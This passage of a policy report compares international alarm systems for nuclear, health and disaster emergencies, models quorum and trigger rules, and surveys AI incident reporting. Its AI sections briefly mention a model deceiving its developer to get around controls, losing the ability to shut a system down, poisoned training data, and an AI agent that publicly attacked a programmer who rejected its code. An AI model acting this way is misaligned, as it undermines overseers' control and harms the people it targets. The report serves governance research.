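The state with jurisdiction or control over the facility or activity where the accident happens must give the warning. This duty applies when radioactive material has escaped, or is likely to, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be physically affected what happened, when and where. It can warn those countries directly or through the IAEA. It must then supply details such as the likely cause, the weather and the results of radiation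 monitoring.

"Forthwith" sets no measurable deadline, though it sounds stricter than the 24 hours in the health regulations. The state with the accident is also the first to judge whether the release could matter to other states. Notification is voluntary for accidents outside the convention's main scope, such as those involving nuclear weapons.

Other countries can act without waiting for the IAEA to declare an emergency. The country concerned rates a nuclear event on the seven-level international scale, and a late rating does little harm because nobody needs it to start work. Japan did not raise the Fukushima accident to the top level until April 12, 2011, a month after it began. By then Japan had already evacuated the surrounding area, and foreign experts were helping.

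Any state that is party to the assistance convention may ask for help, even if the accident happened elsewhere. It can ask another state, the IAEA or another international organization, and should say what kind of help it needs. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. The requesting state normally directs the work on its territory.

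Georgia used this system in early 2002, after three men found abandoned radioactive sources in a forest and used them to keep warm. The IAEA sent experts and helped arrange treatment abroad for the worst injured. A local accident qualified for this help because the assistance convention does not require a danger to other countries.

There is no equivalent of the Charter's proxy request. A neighbor can ask for help with contamination on its own land, but it cannot request a mission to the country where the accident happened. Rescue teams faced a similar obstacle in northern Syria in 2023.

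If a state says nothing about an accident, other countries have to find out for themselves. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance not found in nature. France's nuclear safety institute estimated that it came from somewhere between the Volga River and the Ural Mountains. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none reported an accident that could explain it. A large group of European scientists later pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has a major nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible.

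The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so even a state that knew it was the source could have argued that the convention did not apply. Parties to a dispute must consult one another and may go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both arbitration and the Court when it joins. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report, and it does not let the IAEA inspect the site of a suspected accident without the state's agreement.

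Radiation is fairly easy to measure at a distance, so a government that expects its neighbors to detect a release has less to gain by hiding it. This incentive to report worked only partly in 2017, when scientists could identify the region a release came from but nobody accepted responsibility. It would work even less well for an accident whose effects stayed inside the country, or for a hazard that left no trace in the air.

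### Who triggers, who refuses and what follows

The table compares these systems using the four questions from the start of the report, and gives warning and declaration separate rows where the rules separate them.

| System | Who may trigger it? | On what evidence? | Who can refuse? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulations: notification | The state where the event occurs | Two of four questions answered yes, or one case of certain diseases | Nobody at WHO, though national officials can delay it | Confidential assessment and an offer of help |
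| Health regulations: declaration | WHO's Director-General | An extraordinary event that could spread and need a joint response | The Director-General, after expert advice | Non-binding recommendations, and often money or travel bans |
| Sentinel Asia | Member organizations | A natural disaster in the region | The center in Kobe, and each satellite operator | Regional images and maps, and sometimes a Charter request |
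| Nuclear notification | The state responsible for the facility or activity | A release that could affect another state's safety | Nobody, though the state can stay silent | The IAEA passes on the warning |
| Nuclear assistance | Any party that needs help | Its own account of its needs | Each state asked | Experts, equipment or medical treatment |
| The Charter | Authorized users, and the UN or the center in Kobe for others | A sudden disaster and a complete form | The operator on formal grounds, and members more broadly | Satellite images and maps |
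| Humanitarian scale-up | The Emergency Relief Coordinator | Five criteria without cutoffs | The coordinator, after consultation | Senior leadership, staff and money |

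## When is it better to let any one participant trigger?

If any one of several participants can trigger a response, a real crisis goes unanswered only when all of them miss it. But one mistaken participant is enough to cause a false alarm, so adding participants makes missed events rarer and false alarms more common. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on whether the participants judge independently.

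### Missed events and false alarms

Suppose ten lookouts independently watch a forest. Each spots a real fire 60% of the time and has a 2% chance of mistaking mist for smoke on a day with no fire. If only the head lookout may call the fire brigade, 40% of fires go unreported, and the brigade makes a wasted trip on 2% of days with no fire. If any lookout may call, a fire goes unreported only when all ten miss it, which happens about once in 10,000 fires. But the brigade makes a wasted trip on 18.3% of days with no fire, because one lookout's mistake is enough to send it out.

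In general, suppose that each of n participants detects a real crisis with probability p and raises a false alarm in a quiet period with probability q, independently of the others. If any one of them can trigger the response:

- the chance of missing a crisis is (1 − p)^n
- the chance of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − q)^n

Another option is to require two participants to agree. The response then fails to start if nobody detects the crisis or if only one participant does, so the chance of missing it is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1). A false alarm happens when at least two participants make a mistake in the same quiet period, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)^n − nq(1 − q)^(n − 1). The table applies these formulas to the ten lookouts, along with the corresponding formulas for requiring more participants to agree.

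| Who must raise the alarm | Fires missed | Quiet days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The head lookout | 40% | 2% |
| Any one of ten | 0.01% | 18.3% |
| Any two | 0.17% | 1.6% |
| Any three | 1.2% | 0.09% |
| Any six | 37% | Almost none |
| All ten | 99.4% | Almost none |

Requiring two lookouts to agree produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer fires than relying on the head lookout. Two people rarely imagine smoke on the same day, but when there is a real fire, about six of the ten usually notice it. Requiring a majority loses this advantage. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) argue in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that when a group can make two kinds of error, majority voting is often worse than a well-chosen quorum, meaning a set number of members who must agree.

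Pooling can also reduce both errors in practice. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* combined radiologists' judgments under three rules. Under each rule, larger groups caught more real cases, raised fewer false alarms, and did better than their best member. The gains leveled off at about nine radiologists.

The example is somewhat unfair to central declarers, because the head lookout relies only on what one person can see, while the Emergency Relief Coordinator and WHO's Director-General hear from many people before they decide. A declarer who collected all ten lookouts' reports and acted on any two would make the same errors as the any-two rule. The remaining differences would be the time spent collecting reports and any political reasons the declarer had to hesitate.

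### When participants share a source

The formulas assume independent mistakes, but participants may read the same news, use the same instruments or copy one another. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) analyzes a model in which each participant follows a common source with probability π and otherwise relies on private judgment. If the source is as reliable as the participants, the correlation between any two of their judgments is π². A correlation of only 0.25 can therefore mean that each participant copies the source half the time.

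The next table applies this model to the lookouts. Each cell gives the share of fires missed, followed by the share of quiet days with a false alarm.

| Rule | Independent | Copy half the time | Copy 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head lookout | 40% / 2% | 40% / 2% | 40% / 2% |
| Any one of ten | 0.01% / 18.3% | 1.1% / 11.4% | 21.5% / 3.9% |
| Any two of ten | 0.17% / 1.6% | 6.0% / 2.4% | 35.3% / 2.0% |

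When the lookouts copy each other half the time, the any-one rule misses about a hundred times as many fires as it does without copying, though still few. When they copy 90% of the time, ten lookouts are not much better than one. Copying reduces detection more under the any-two rule, because a second opinion that repeats the first adds no information. It also makes false alarms less frequent under the any-one rule, because the lookouts tend to make the same mistakes on the same days.

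Participants who never speak to each other can still rely on the same source. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* points out that jurors respond to the evidence before them and have no direct access to the truth. If that evidence is misleading, adding more jurors will not correct for it. In Ituri in 2026, ten more laboratories using the same unsuitable Ebola test would have made no difference, but one with a different test might have found the outbreak weeks earlier.

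### How likely does a crisis have to be?

Someone who receives an alarm has to decide whether it is worth acting on. Let r be the probability that the crisis is real, C the cost of a false alarm, and L the loss that a timely response prevents, after subtracting what the response itself costs. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − r)C, from the chance that there is no crisis. Doing nothing has an expected cost of rL. Acting is better when rL is greater than (1 − r)C, which means when

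r > C / (C + L)

The break-even probability is how likely an alarm must be to be real before acting on it is worthwhile. Suppose satellite maps cost 1 unit if nobody needs them and prevent a loss of 99 units if somebody does. The break-even probability is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so it makes sense to send the maps even when the alarm is very probably false. If closing an industrial site costs 50 units when the site is safe and prevents a loss of 100 units when it isn't, the break-even probability is 50/(50 + 100), or about 33%.

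Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses similar reasoning to explain why the body often overreacts. Vomiting is unpleasant but far less harmful than leaving a poison in the stomach, so a well-adjusted body will vomit many times when it doesn't need to. Nesse limits the principle to cases where the response does little harm, the danger is grave and its presence is uncertain. The principle therefore supports frequent satellite activations much better than frequent closures.

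The probability that a single alarm is genuine also depends on how common real crises are. Suppose there is a real fire on one day in 100. Over 10,000 days, a lookout will report 60 of the 100 real fires, but will also report smoke on 198 of the 9,900 days without one. Only 60 of the 258 reports, or 23%, are therefore genuine, which is well above the 1% needed to justify assistance but below the 33% needed to justify the closure. If a second lookout independently reports a fire on the same day, the probability rises to 90%, which is enough to justify either.

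### How many participants should have to agree?

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Sah and Stiglitz studied the same choice for organizations that accept or reject projects. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it. In a hierarchy, each level sees only the projects approved by the level below, and every level must approve. A committee accepts a project if at least k of its n members do. If each of n people independently approves a good project with probability p, a polyarchy accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n and a hierarchy with probability p^n.

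The Charter is close to a polyarchy, while the scale-up resembles a hierarchy because it has successive stages of consultation. Such a chain can reject good requests even when the officials are careful. If four levels each approve 90% of the genuine crises they see, only 66% are approved at all four.

Sah and Stiglitz found that the best quorum is larger when more of the projects are bad or when bad ones do more damage. If approving every project would make a profit on average, and individuals are more likely to reject good projects than to accept bad ones, the best quorum is smaller than a majority. The best quorum also grows with the committee, because a fixed quorum becomes easier to reach as more people join, but it grows by less than the number of new members.

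The next table combines the error rates with the costs over 10,000 days, 100 of them with a real fire, assuming the lookouts err independently. The last two columns give the total cost of both kinds of error for the cheap assistance and the costly closure described above.

| Rule | Missed | False alarms | Cost of errors, cheap assistance | Cost of errors, costly closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head lookout | 40 | 198 | 4,158 | 13,900 |
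| Any one of ten | 0.01 | 1,811 | 1,812 | 90,550 |
| Any two | 0.2 | 160 | 177 | 8,025 |
| Any three | 1.2 | 9 | 130 | 551 |

For cheap assistance, the any-one rule costs less than half as much as relying on the head lookout, but for the costly closure it costs more than six times as much. A quorum of three is cheapest in both cases, so even for cheap assistance, the theory supports the any-one rule only over a single declarer who works alone.

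The table leaves out delay, which is the strongest reason to act on one alarm. Waiting for a second report takes hours or days, and the help may be worth less by then. In this example, the any-one rule is better than the any-two rule if waiting destroys more than about a sixth of the value of cheap assistance. Animal groups face a similar choice. According to *The relative contribution of acoustic signals versus movement cues in group coordination*, they can base decisions about an imminent predator attack on information from just a few individuals, which is faster but more prone to error. A group choosing a migration route does better to pool information from more members.

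Sah and Stiglitz also compared delays. They found that a hierarchy is slowest because its levels evaluate a project one after another, and a committee is fastest because its members evaluate it simultaneously. A polyarchy falls in between, but only because they assumed that a project goes to one unit at a time. Disaster agencies can all watch the same storm at once, so the first to notice a threat can trigger immediately.

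### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what can go wrong when any member of a well-meaning group can act alone. In one example, 20 countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead. The most optimistic country has then decided for everyone, and in a large group the highest estimate of an action's value is likely to be too high.

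In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates it with a random error. If V is negative, each agent has some probability p of wrongly thinking it positive. The chance that at least one acts, which is the chance of a false alarm under the any-one rule, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

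The model makes several assumptions:

- All agents want what is best for everyone.
- Their errors are independent, and they are no more likely to overestimate than to underestimate.
- The value of the action does not depend on who takes it.
- Each agent acts on personal judgment alone, and the others cannot stop it.

The problem is likely to be worse if agents are selfish as well as mistaken, and it is milder if they share information or can reverse the action. The curse does the Charter very little harm, because nobody has to undo an unneeded image. A wrongly closed factory can reopen, but its owners and workers will already have lost money.

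Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which any one member can block an action that needs everyone's consent. The more members there are, the more likely it is that one of them underestimates the benefits. They give the UN Security Council veto as an example, while accepting that many vetoes reflect national interests instead. Requiring unanimity, rather than letting any one participant trigger a response, would therefore lead to too few responses instead of too many.

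"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that agents make themselves less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias toward action. They can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They can also leave the decision to an existing institution or a majority vote or, if they cannot communicate, act only if they think a majority would agree. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped certain genetic experiments until a conference, held at Asilomar the following February, could agree on safety rules.

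An agent can also allow for the curse without consulting anyone, by asking how likely it would be to be right if it were the only one in favor of acting. Under an any-one rule, a lookout's call makes a difference only if nobody else calls. A report from one lookout is genuine 23% of the time, but if the other nine have also checked and seen no smoke, the probability falls to about one in 10,000, which is too low to justify even cheap assistance. That lower figure doesn't apply if the others have not looked yet. The first doctor to notice an outbreak is alone for a while, and at that stage the silence of other doctors is little evidence against an outbreak.

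Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history does not clearly support conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would probably have objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critique of their argument, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They add that if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may have pushed behavior closer to the right level. This defense is reasonable, but it means we cannot conclude from the model alone that a particular network has too many triggers. A disaster agency afraid of embarrassing its government, for example, may need encouragement to call more often.

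### When everyone waits for someone else

An any-one rule can also fail because each participant leaves it to another to trigger. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of a driver who sees debris on a busy road and wonders whether to phone the authorities. Another call is wasted effort if somebody has already phoned, but if every driver assumes somebody has, nobody reports the hazard. The sociologist Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modelled this kind of situation as a game.

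In the game, all n participants receive a benefit U if at least one of them reports, and anyone who reports pays a cost K, which is less than U. Someone acting alone would always report. In a group, each participant compares the certain cost of reporting with the risk that nobody else will do it. These balance when K equals U multiplied by the chance that all the other n − 1 participants stay silent. At that point:

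- each participant stays silent with probability (K/U)^(1/(n − 1))
- nobody reports with probability (K/U)^(n/(n − 1))

Suppose the burden of reporting is a fifth of its benefit. With two participants, each reports 80% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports is 4%. With ten, each reports 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports rises to 16.7%, approaching 20% as the group grows further. Extra participants therefore increase the number of missed events here, whereas they reduce it in the error model.

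Experiments confirm only half of this prediction. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments have typically not shown that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer.

*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) gives a convincing reason to let any one participant trigger. In this experiment, one person steadily lost money until a bystander paid a fixed amount to stop the loss. Most lone bystanders paid immediately. With two bystanders, most people waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer. Yet the person losing money was more likely to get help in the larger groups, and got it sooner. About 30% of participants never helped, so a victim with one bystander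 had about a 30% chance of getting no help. With four bystanders, the chance that all of them were people who never helped was less than 1%.

Some people also want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues gave all but one member of each group a $10 bonus, then asked for a volunteer to give up a small sum so that the member left out could have some money too. Between 15% and 36% of participants were eager to be the one who paid. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the group learned who had paid, and lowest when it cost $4 and nobody found out. The chance that ten people chosen at random include no one who is eager is 20% if 15% of people are eager, and about 1% if 36% are. This suggests making reporting easy and giving credit to those who report, though students giving up a few dollars are a weak guide to how governments behave.

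Real participants can also differ from those in the game because they have different duties. When a flood strikes Kenya, the Kenyan disaster agency is the obvious one to call the Charter, and UNOSAT is a backup. Having an obvious first caller reduces the temptation to wait but does not remove it. The agency may still assume that UNOSAT will call, and nobody called the Charter for several of the deadliest floods of 2024.

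Whether participants trigger too often or too rarely depends largely on who benefits and who bears the burden. A health ministry that fears travel bans has reason to stay silent about an outbreak, because reporting it would hurt its own country while others share the benefit. Callers have reason to trigger too often when they gain attention or help and the burden falls on others. Charter users pay nothing for maps, but they also gain little from maps they don't need.

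### Misuse and alarm fatigue

In both the error model and the unilateralist's curse, false alarms are honest mistakes. If one lookout instead deliberately reports smoke every day, the any-one rule produces a false alarm on every quiet day. Requiring two lookouts to agree cuts the share of quiet days with a false alarm to 17%, and requiring three cuts it to 1.3%. The any-one rule works better against deliberate silence. If one lookout takes a bribe to ignore fires, the other nine will miss only 0.03% of them. If the head lookout is the sole declarer and takes the bribe, nobody reports any fire.

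Malicious callers also make honest ones less believable. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models a British hospital whose managers receive a report without knowing how serious the problem is or whether the whistleblower is genuine or vexatious. They can therefore dismiss a true report because they wrongly think the whistleblower is vexatious. Checking identities in advance, as the Charter does, helps against impostors but gives less protection against an authorized participant with something to gain. The gain is greater for restrictive measures, which a participant might use to shut down a competitor.

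Honest mistakes can cause a similar loss of trust if there are enough of them. People who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. Under the any-one rule in the cost table, the brigade receives 1,811 false alarms for every 100 real ones, so only about one alarm in 19 is genuine. If the brigade ignored 40% of alarms at random, it would miss as many fires as under the head lookout. With a quorum of two, more than a third of alarms would be genuine.

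Each false alarm reduces the chance that people will respond properly to the next one. The break-even formula accounts for this loss only if C includes it along with the fuel and wages for one wasted trip. The loss probably varies a great deal. A satellite operator can program a camera well without believing in the emergency, but a family told to leave home for the fifth time has to be persuaded.

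### How real networks differ from the model

The biggest difference is that most participants are not watching the same event. Chile's disaster agency, for example, does not monitor floods in Nepal. If all 107 of the Charter's authorized users were watching the same quiet period, and each had a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, the any-one rule would produce a false alarm 88% of the time. For a typical disaster, though, probably only the national agency, a UN body and perhaps a regional center would realistically call. With three callers and the lookouts' error rates, the any-one rule misses 6.4% of crises and gives a false alarm in 5.9% of quiet periods. Both the benefits and the dangers of distributed triggering are therefore smaller than one would expect from the number of authorized users.

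Participants also differ in skill and readiness to act. Losing UNOSAT or the center in Kobe would harm the Charter much more than losing a user who rarely calls. Error rates are not fixed either, as Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge. A lookout who knows that nine others are watching may watch less carefully. If a second person must agree, a lookout who knows this may report fainter smoke, which would cancel part of the benefit of the quorum.

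Real emergencies rarely divide into crises and quiet periods. A river can rise for a week, and a request for help that looks premature on Monday may be overdue by Thursday. The cost of a false alarm also depends on what else is happening. Sending experienced staff to a minor crisis does more harm when a major one is short of them. If this doubled that cost, C, from 50 to 100 while L stayed at 100, the break-even probability would rise from 33% to 50%.

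## Who can raise an international alarm about AI today?

In December 2026, nobody can start a joint international response to an AI emergency the way a disaster agency can activate the Charter. AI companies must report certain incidents to the European Union and California, and, from January 1, 2027, to New York. Officials who receive a report may warn other governments, but no binding AI rule requires them to, and a warning does not trigger any prearranged help.

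### Where reports go now

Most of the legal deadlines in the table come from *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

| Channel | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What follows internationally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, longer for other harms | Nothing required outside the EU |
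| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Nothing required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Nothing required |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Member institutes, which also learn from companies | One another | No deadline | Joint research and testing |
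| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Each other | Unclear | A warning to one other country |

The two-day and five-day limits are in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", most of which count only if they cause harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

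SB 53 also lets members of the public, such as a worried engineer or user, report a critical safety incident directly to the Office of Emergency Services. That office is a state agency and has no duty to tell anyone abroad.

The institutes in the international network test AI models for their governments, and some have agreements with leading companies. These contacts would be useful in an emergency, but the network has no formal role in one. The US–China channel, however, is meant for incidents. Axios reported that the United States announced it after a summit in September 2026. The channel links two governments, so a company or a third country would presumably have to persuade one of them to use it.

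Intelligence agencies can also raise an alarm together. In June 2026, the Five Eyes partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) publicly warned that serious AI-powered cyberattacks could be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They urged company boards to make sure their defenses would work in a real incident. The warning was about a trend, and it started no joint response.

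### What the reporting laws would miss

In a paper for an AI governance program run by the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, Gomez and colleagues found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They also found that existing laws would miss some of the incidents that most need one.

The laws mostly require a report only after harm is confirmed. A company may notice that someone has stolen a model's weights, but it will probably never see what the thief does with them. By the time anyone can connect a death to the theft, it may be too late to contain the damage. The gap is narrower in Europe, where signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to report such a theft within five days, even if they only have good reason to suspect that their model was involved.

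SB 53 and the AI Act both treat incidents one at a time and have no rule for adding up small harms. If a chatbot slightly harms a million people, each case may be too minor to report.

Some legal definitions are also hard to apply quickly. For example, the AI Act counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident, but an engineer looking at strange model behavior can't easily test for that. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on measurable substitutes for such definitions.

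Near misses have no reporting channel of their own. Under the Code of Practice, a company may mention a near miss in its updates on an unresolved serious incident, which are due every four weeks. It may also mention one in the final report, which is due up to 60 days after the incident is resolved. A near miss that isn't connected to a serious incident might reach the AI Office only when the company next revises its safety documents, and the company decides whether it is important enough to include.

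### Eight criteria for going international

Gomez and colleagues began with 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI rules, incident databases and emergency systems in other fields, including the humanitarian scale-up. They kept eight and arranged them in a flowchart with three possible results. "Escalate" means mobilizing an international response, "alert" means sending information or offering support, and "discard" means taking no international action. The person assessing an incident asks:

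1. **Did AI help cause it?** If the answer is probably no, discard it. If the evidence is weak, keep the case open while investigating.
2. **Is the AI system in scope?** Some laws exclude military systems, but the authors propose no exclusions.
3. **Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?** There are three: an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.
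4. **Is it part of a pattern?** If related incidents share a cause, assess their combined harm. The time limit for linking them is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar use or group of victims, and 90 for similar behavior in different models.
5. **How severe is the harm?** Escalate if it reaches level four or five on a five-level scale.
6. **Is it spreading across borders in a way that needs a joint response?** If so, escalate.
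7. **Will permanent harm affect other countries?** Escalate if dealing with it requires international coordination, even if the incident itself is contained.
8. **Was it a near miss or a sign of a wider hazard?** If so, send an alert. Otherwise, discard it.

The conditions for immediate escalation resemble the short list of diseases that states must always report to WHO. The threshold for evidence of harm is low, since the conditions can be met before anyone has been hurt.

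The assessor judges permanent harm by scoring recovery in four stages: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology, and restoring social conditions such as public trust. Each score, D, ranges from 0 for full recovery to 1 for none. If the developer has permanently lost control, the last two stages automatically score 1. Suppose somebody plants false information in a model's training data. Engineers can block the source, so the first score may be close to 0, but the damage to the model may be permanent unless they retrain it at great expense.

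Early in an incident, assessors use the worst value of D that fits the first reports and revise it later. Gomez and colleagues base this on work in environmental economics by Arrow and Fisher, who showed the value of keeping options open when an action may do irreversible damage and better information may arrive. Starting from the worst case will also produce more false alarms. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback when AI's role is uncertain, because escalating on weak evidence could cause needless disruption and reduce trust in the process.

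### Ten incidents as a test

The paper applies the flowchart to ten documented incidents and variations on them. Five of the ten incidents came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

| Incident | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Sexualized deepfakes | Users of xAI's Grok made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, some of minors | Escalate |
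| Psychological harm | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors such as mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Influence campaign | Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news in several countries | Escalate |
| Poisoned training data | A Russian-linked network filled websites with propaganda for AI models to absorb | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers reached 1.5 million access tokens on a platform for AI agents in under three minutes | Alert |
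| Hostile agent | An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Authorities disrupted the plot, and AI's role was unknown | Discard |
| Military targeting | Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets with little human review | Discard |
| School shooting in Canada | OpenAI had flagged the attacker's violent chats but had not alerted the authorities | Discard |

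The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage campaign. The other cases exposed several problems, some of which the paper doesn't resolve.

The paper discards the military case on the grounds that military incidents are excluded, although its flowchart has no such exclusion. By the paper's estimate, the case would have reached the highest severity level, making it the worst incident in the test. The paper also gives conflicting reasons for escalating the deepfake case. In one passage, the combined harm is severe enough. In another, the harm falls short of level four in every category, and the case escalates only because the images spread across borders. The severity scale has no good measure of psychological distress or loss of dignity, and it gives no extra weight to harm to children.

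The Canadian shooting also fits the framework poorly. Gomez and colleagues use it to show the danger of waiting too long to report, since OpenAI had closed the attacker's account but judged that the threat did not meet its standard for calling the police. Yet the flowchart excludes the case because AI was a possible source of warning, not a cause of the attack. This limit is defensible for an international AI response, but another example would have supported their argument better.

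Investigators connected the incidents in the Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened, by which time the 30-, 60- and 90-day limits would have expired. An official following the flowchart at the time might have assessed each incident separately and missed the campaign.

Setting a threshold for an alarm is even harder when the harm is continuous. A chatbot used worldwide will always have some users in distress, so the test for harm spreading across borders would always be met. An emergency label soon loses its meaning if it is permanent, as the humanitarian system found with its long-running Level 3 activations. One proposal is to follow banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. No AI company or regulator has agreed on such a baseline with others, so each company in effect chooses its own.

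The authors chose the incidents and applied the criteria themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different decisions. They also had no independent list of incidents that deserved an international response. The exercise is good evidence that parts of the current laws are hard to apply, but it can't give error rates for the new criteria.

### Who would apply the criteria?

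Gomez and colleagues leave the choice of institution to later work, but their findings rule out relying on the companies alone. AI developers are usually the first to see a danger and have the least incentive to report it. They also can't see inside one another's systems. A single company can check whether two incidents share a technical fault in its own model, but only a central body with data from many companies could reliably spot the same dangerous behavior in rival products.

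Even that body would miss some cases. Three of the four incidents in the Russian influence campaign left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors discovered the connections. A reporting system would therefore have to accept information from people outside the AI industry.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest mapping who can observe each stage of an incident before deciding where to put the triggers. The same mapping would help identify who should be able to raise the alarm. Officials would also need to know in advance which countries could handle an AI incident alone. Countries assess their own readiness for epidemics every year and send the results to WHO, but nobody collects comparable information for AI.

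### Preparing the response before the crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) focus more on what governments would do after an alarm. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, they argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding global rules almost impossible for now. A crisis might make governments more willing to cooperate, but they would have no time to negotiate from scratch.

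They therefore want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" treaties now and leave the hardest political decisions for later. States would agree on the core purpose and obligations, divide the rest into modules that could be matched to a particular crisis, and plan to enforce the treaty through existing means. The proposal's precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft had existed for years before governments were ready to adopt it.

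The drafts would include "red lines", risks that governments had agreed in advance were unacceptable. Crossing one, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon, could activate a set procedure such as reporting the incident. Within each country, emergency powers would start automatically under defined conditions, subject to courts and democratic scrutiny. These powers would let officials demand data quickly or temporarily restrict an AI system. Someone would still have to judge whether the conditions had been met, and Wilkinson and colleagues don't say who would do this for the international red lines.

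One proposal would have AI safety and security institutes carry out the response, and would give them formal crisis duties, more money and closer access to political leaders. The international network of institutes could also host rapid-response teams to help diagnose a threat and stop it from spreading. The proposal would begin with allied countries that already share intelligence. Starting with allies is realistic, but it would leave out China and many of the countries least able to respond alone.

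Their case for waiting for a crisis rests mainly on three examples. The 2008 financial crisis led to stronger international banking rules, and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack led to stronger national cyber agencies. Covid-19 did far more damage than either, yet they judge that it produced little or no lasting international arrangements. They conclude that cooperation is most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally and occurs in a field with established institutions. An AI disaster caused by one country's company and harming mainly another country would fail the first condition, and probably the second.

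They also recommend private channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. The US–China incident channel followed six months later, which suggests that narrow cooperation was possible without waiting for a disaster.

China has made some domestic preparations. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor. Guidelines issued that September divide incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of China's general emergency system: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

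Zhang and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in November 2025 under another title, propose additions to the prevention and warning phases. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safety measures for each level of danger. For example, if tests showed that a new model was good at helping people make biological weapons, its developer would have to apply stronger safeguards. Because a test result triggers these measures, they can take effect before any incident. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less concerned with fire escapes, so their plan includes no way for one country to call on others.

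Their comparison offers some encouragement, because official documents in China, the EU and California all recognize the danger that AI could help make weapons of mass destruction, assist cyberattacks or escape human control. These dangers are close to the conditions for immediate escalation in Gomez and colleagues' flowchart. Governments may find it easier to agree on a short list of such dangers than on a threshold for deaths or financial losses.

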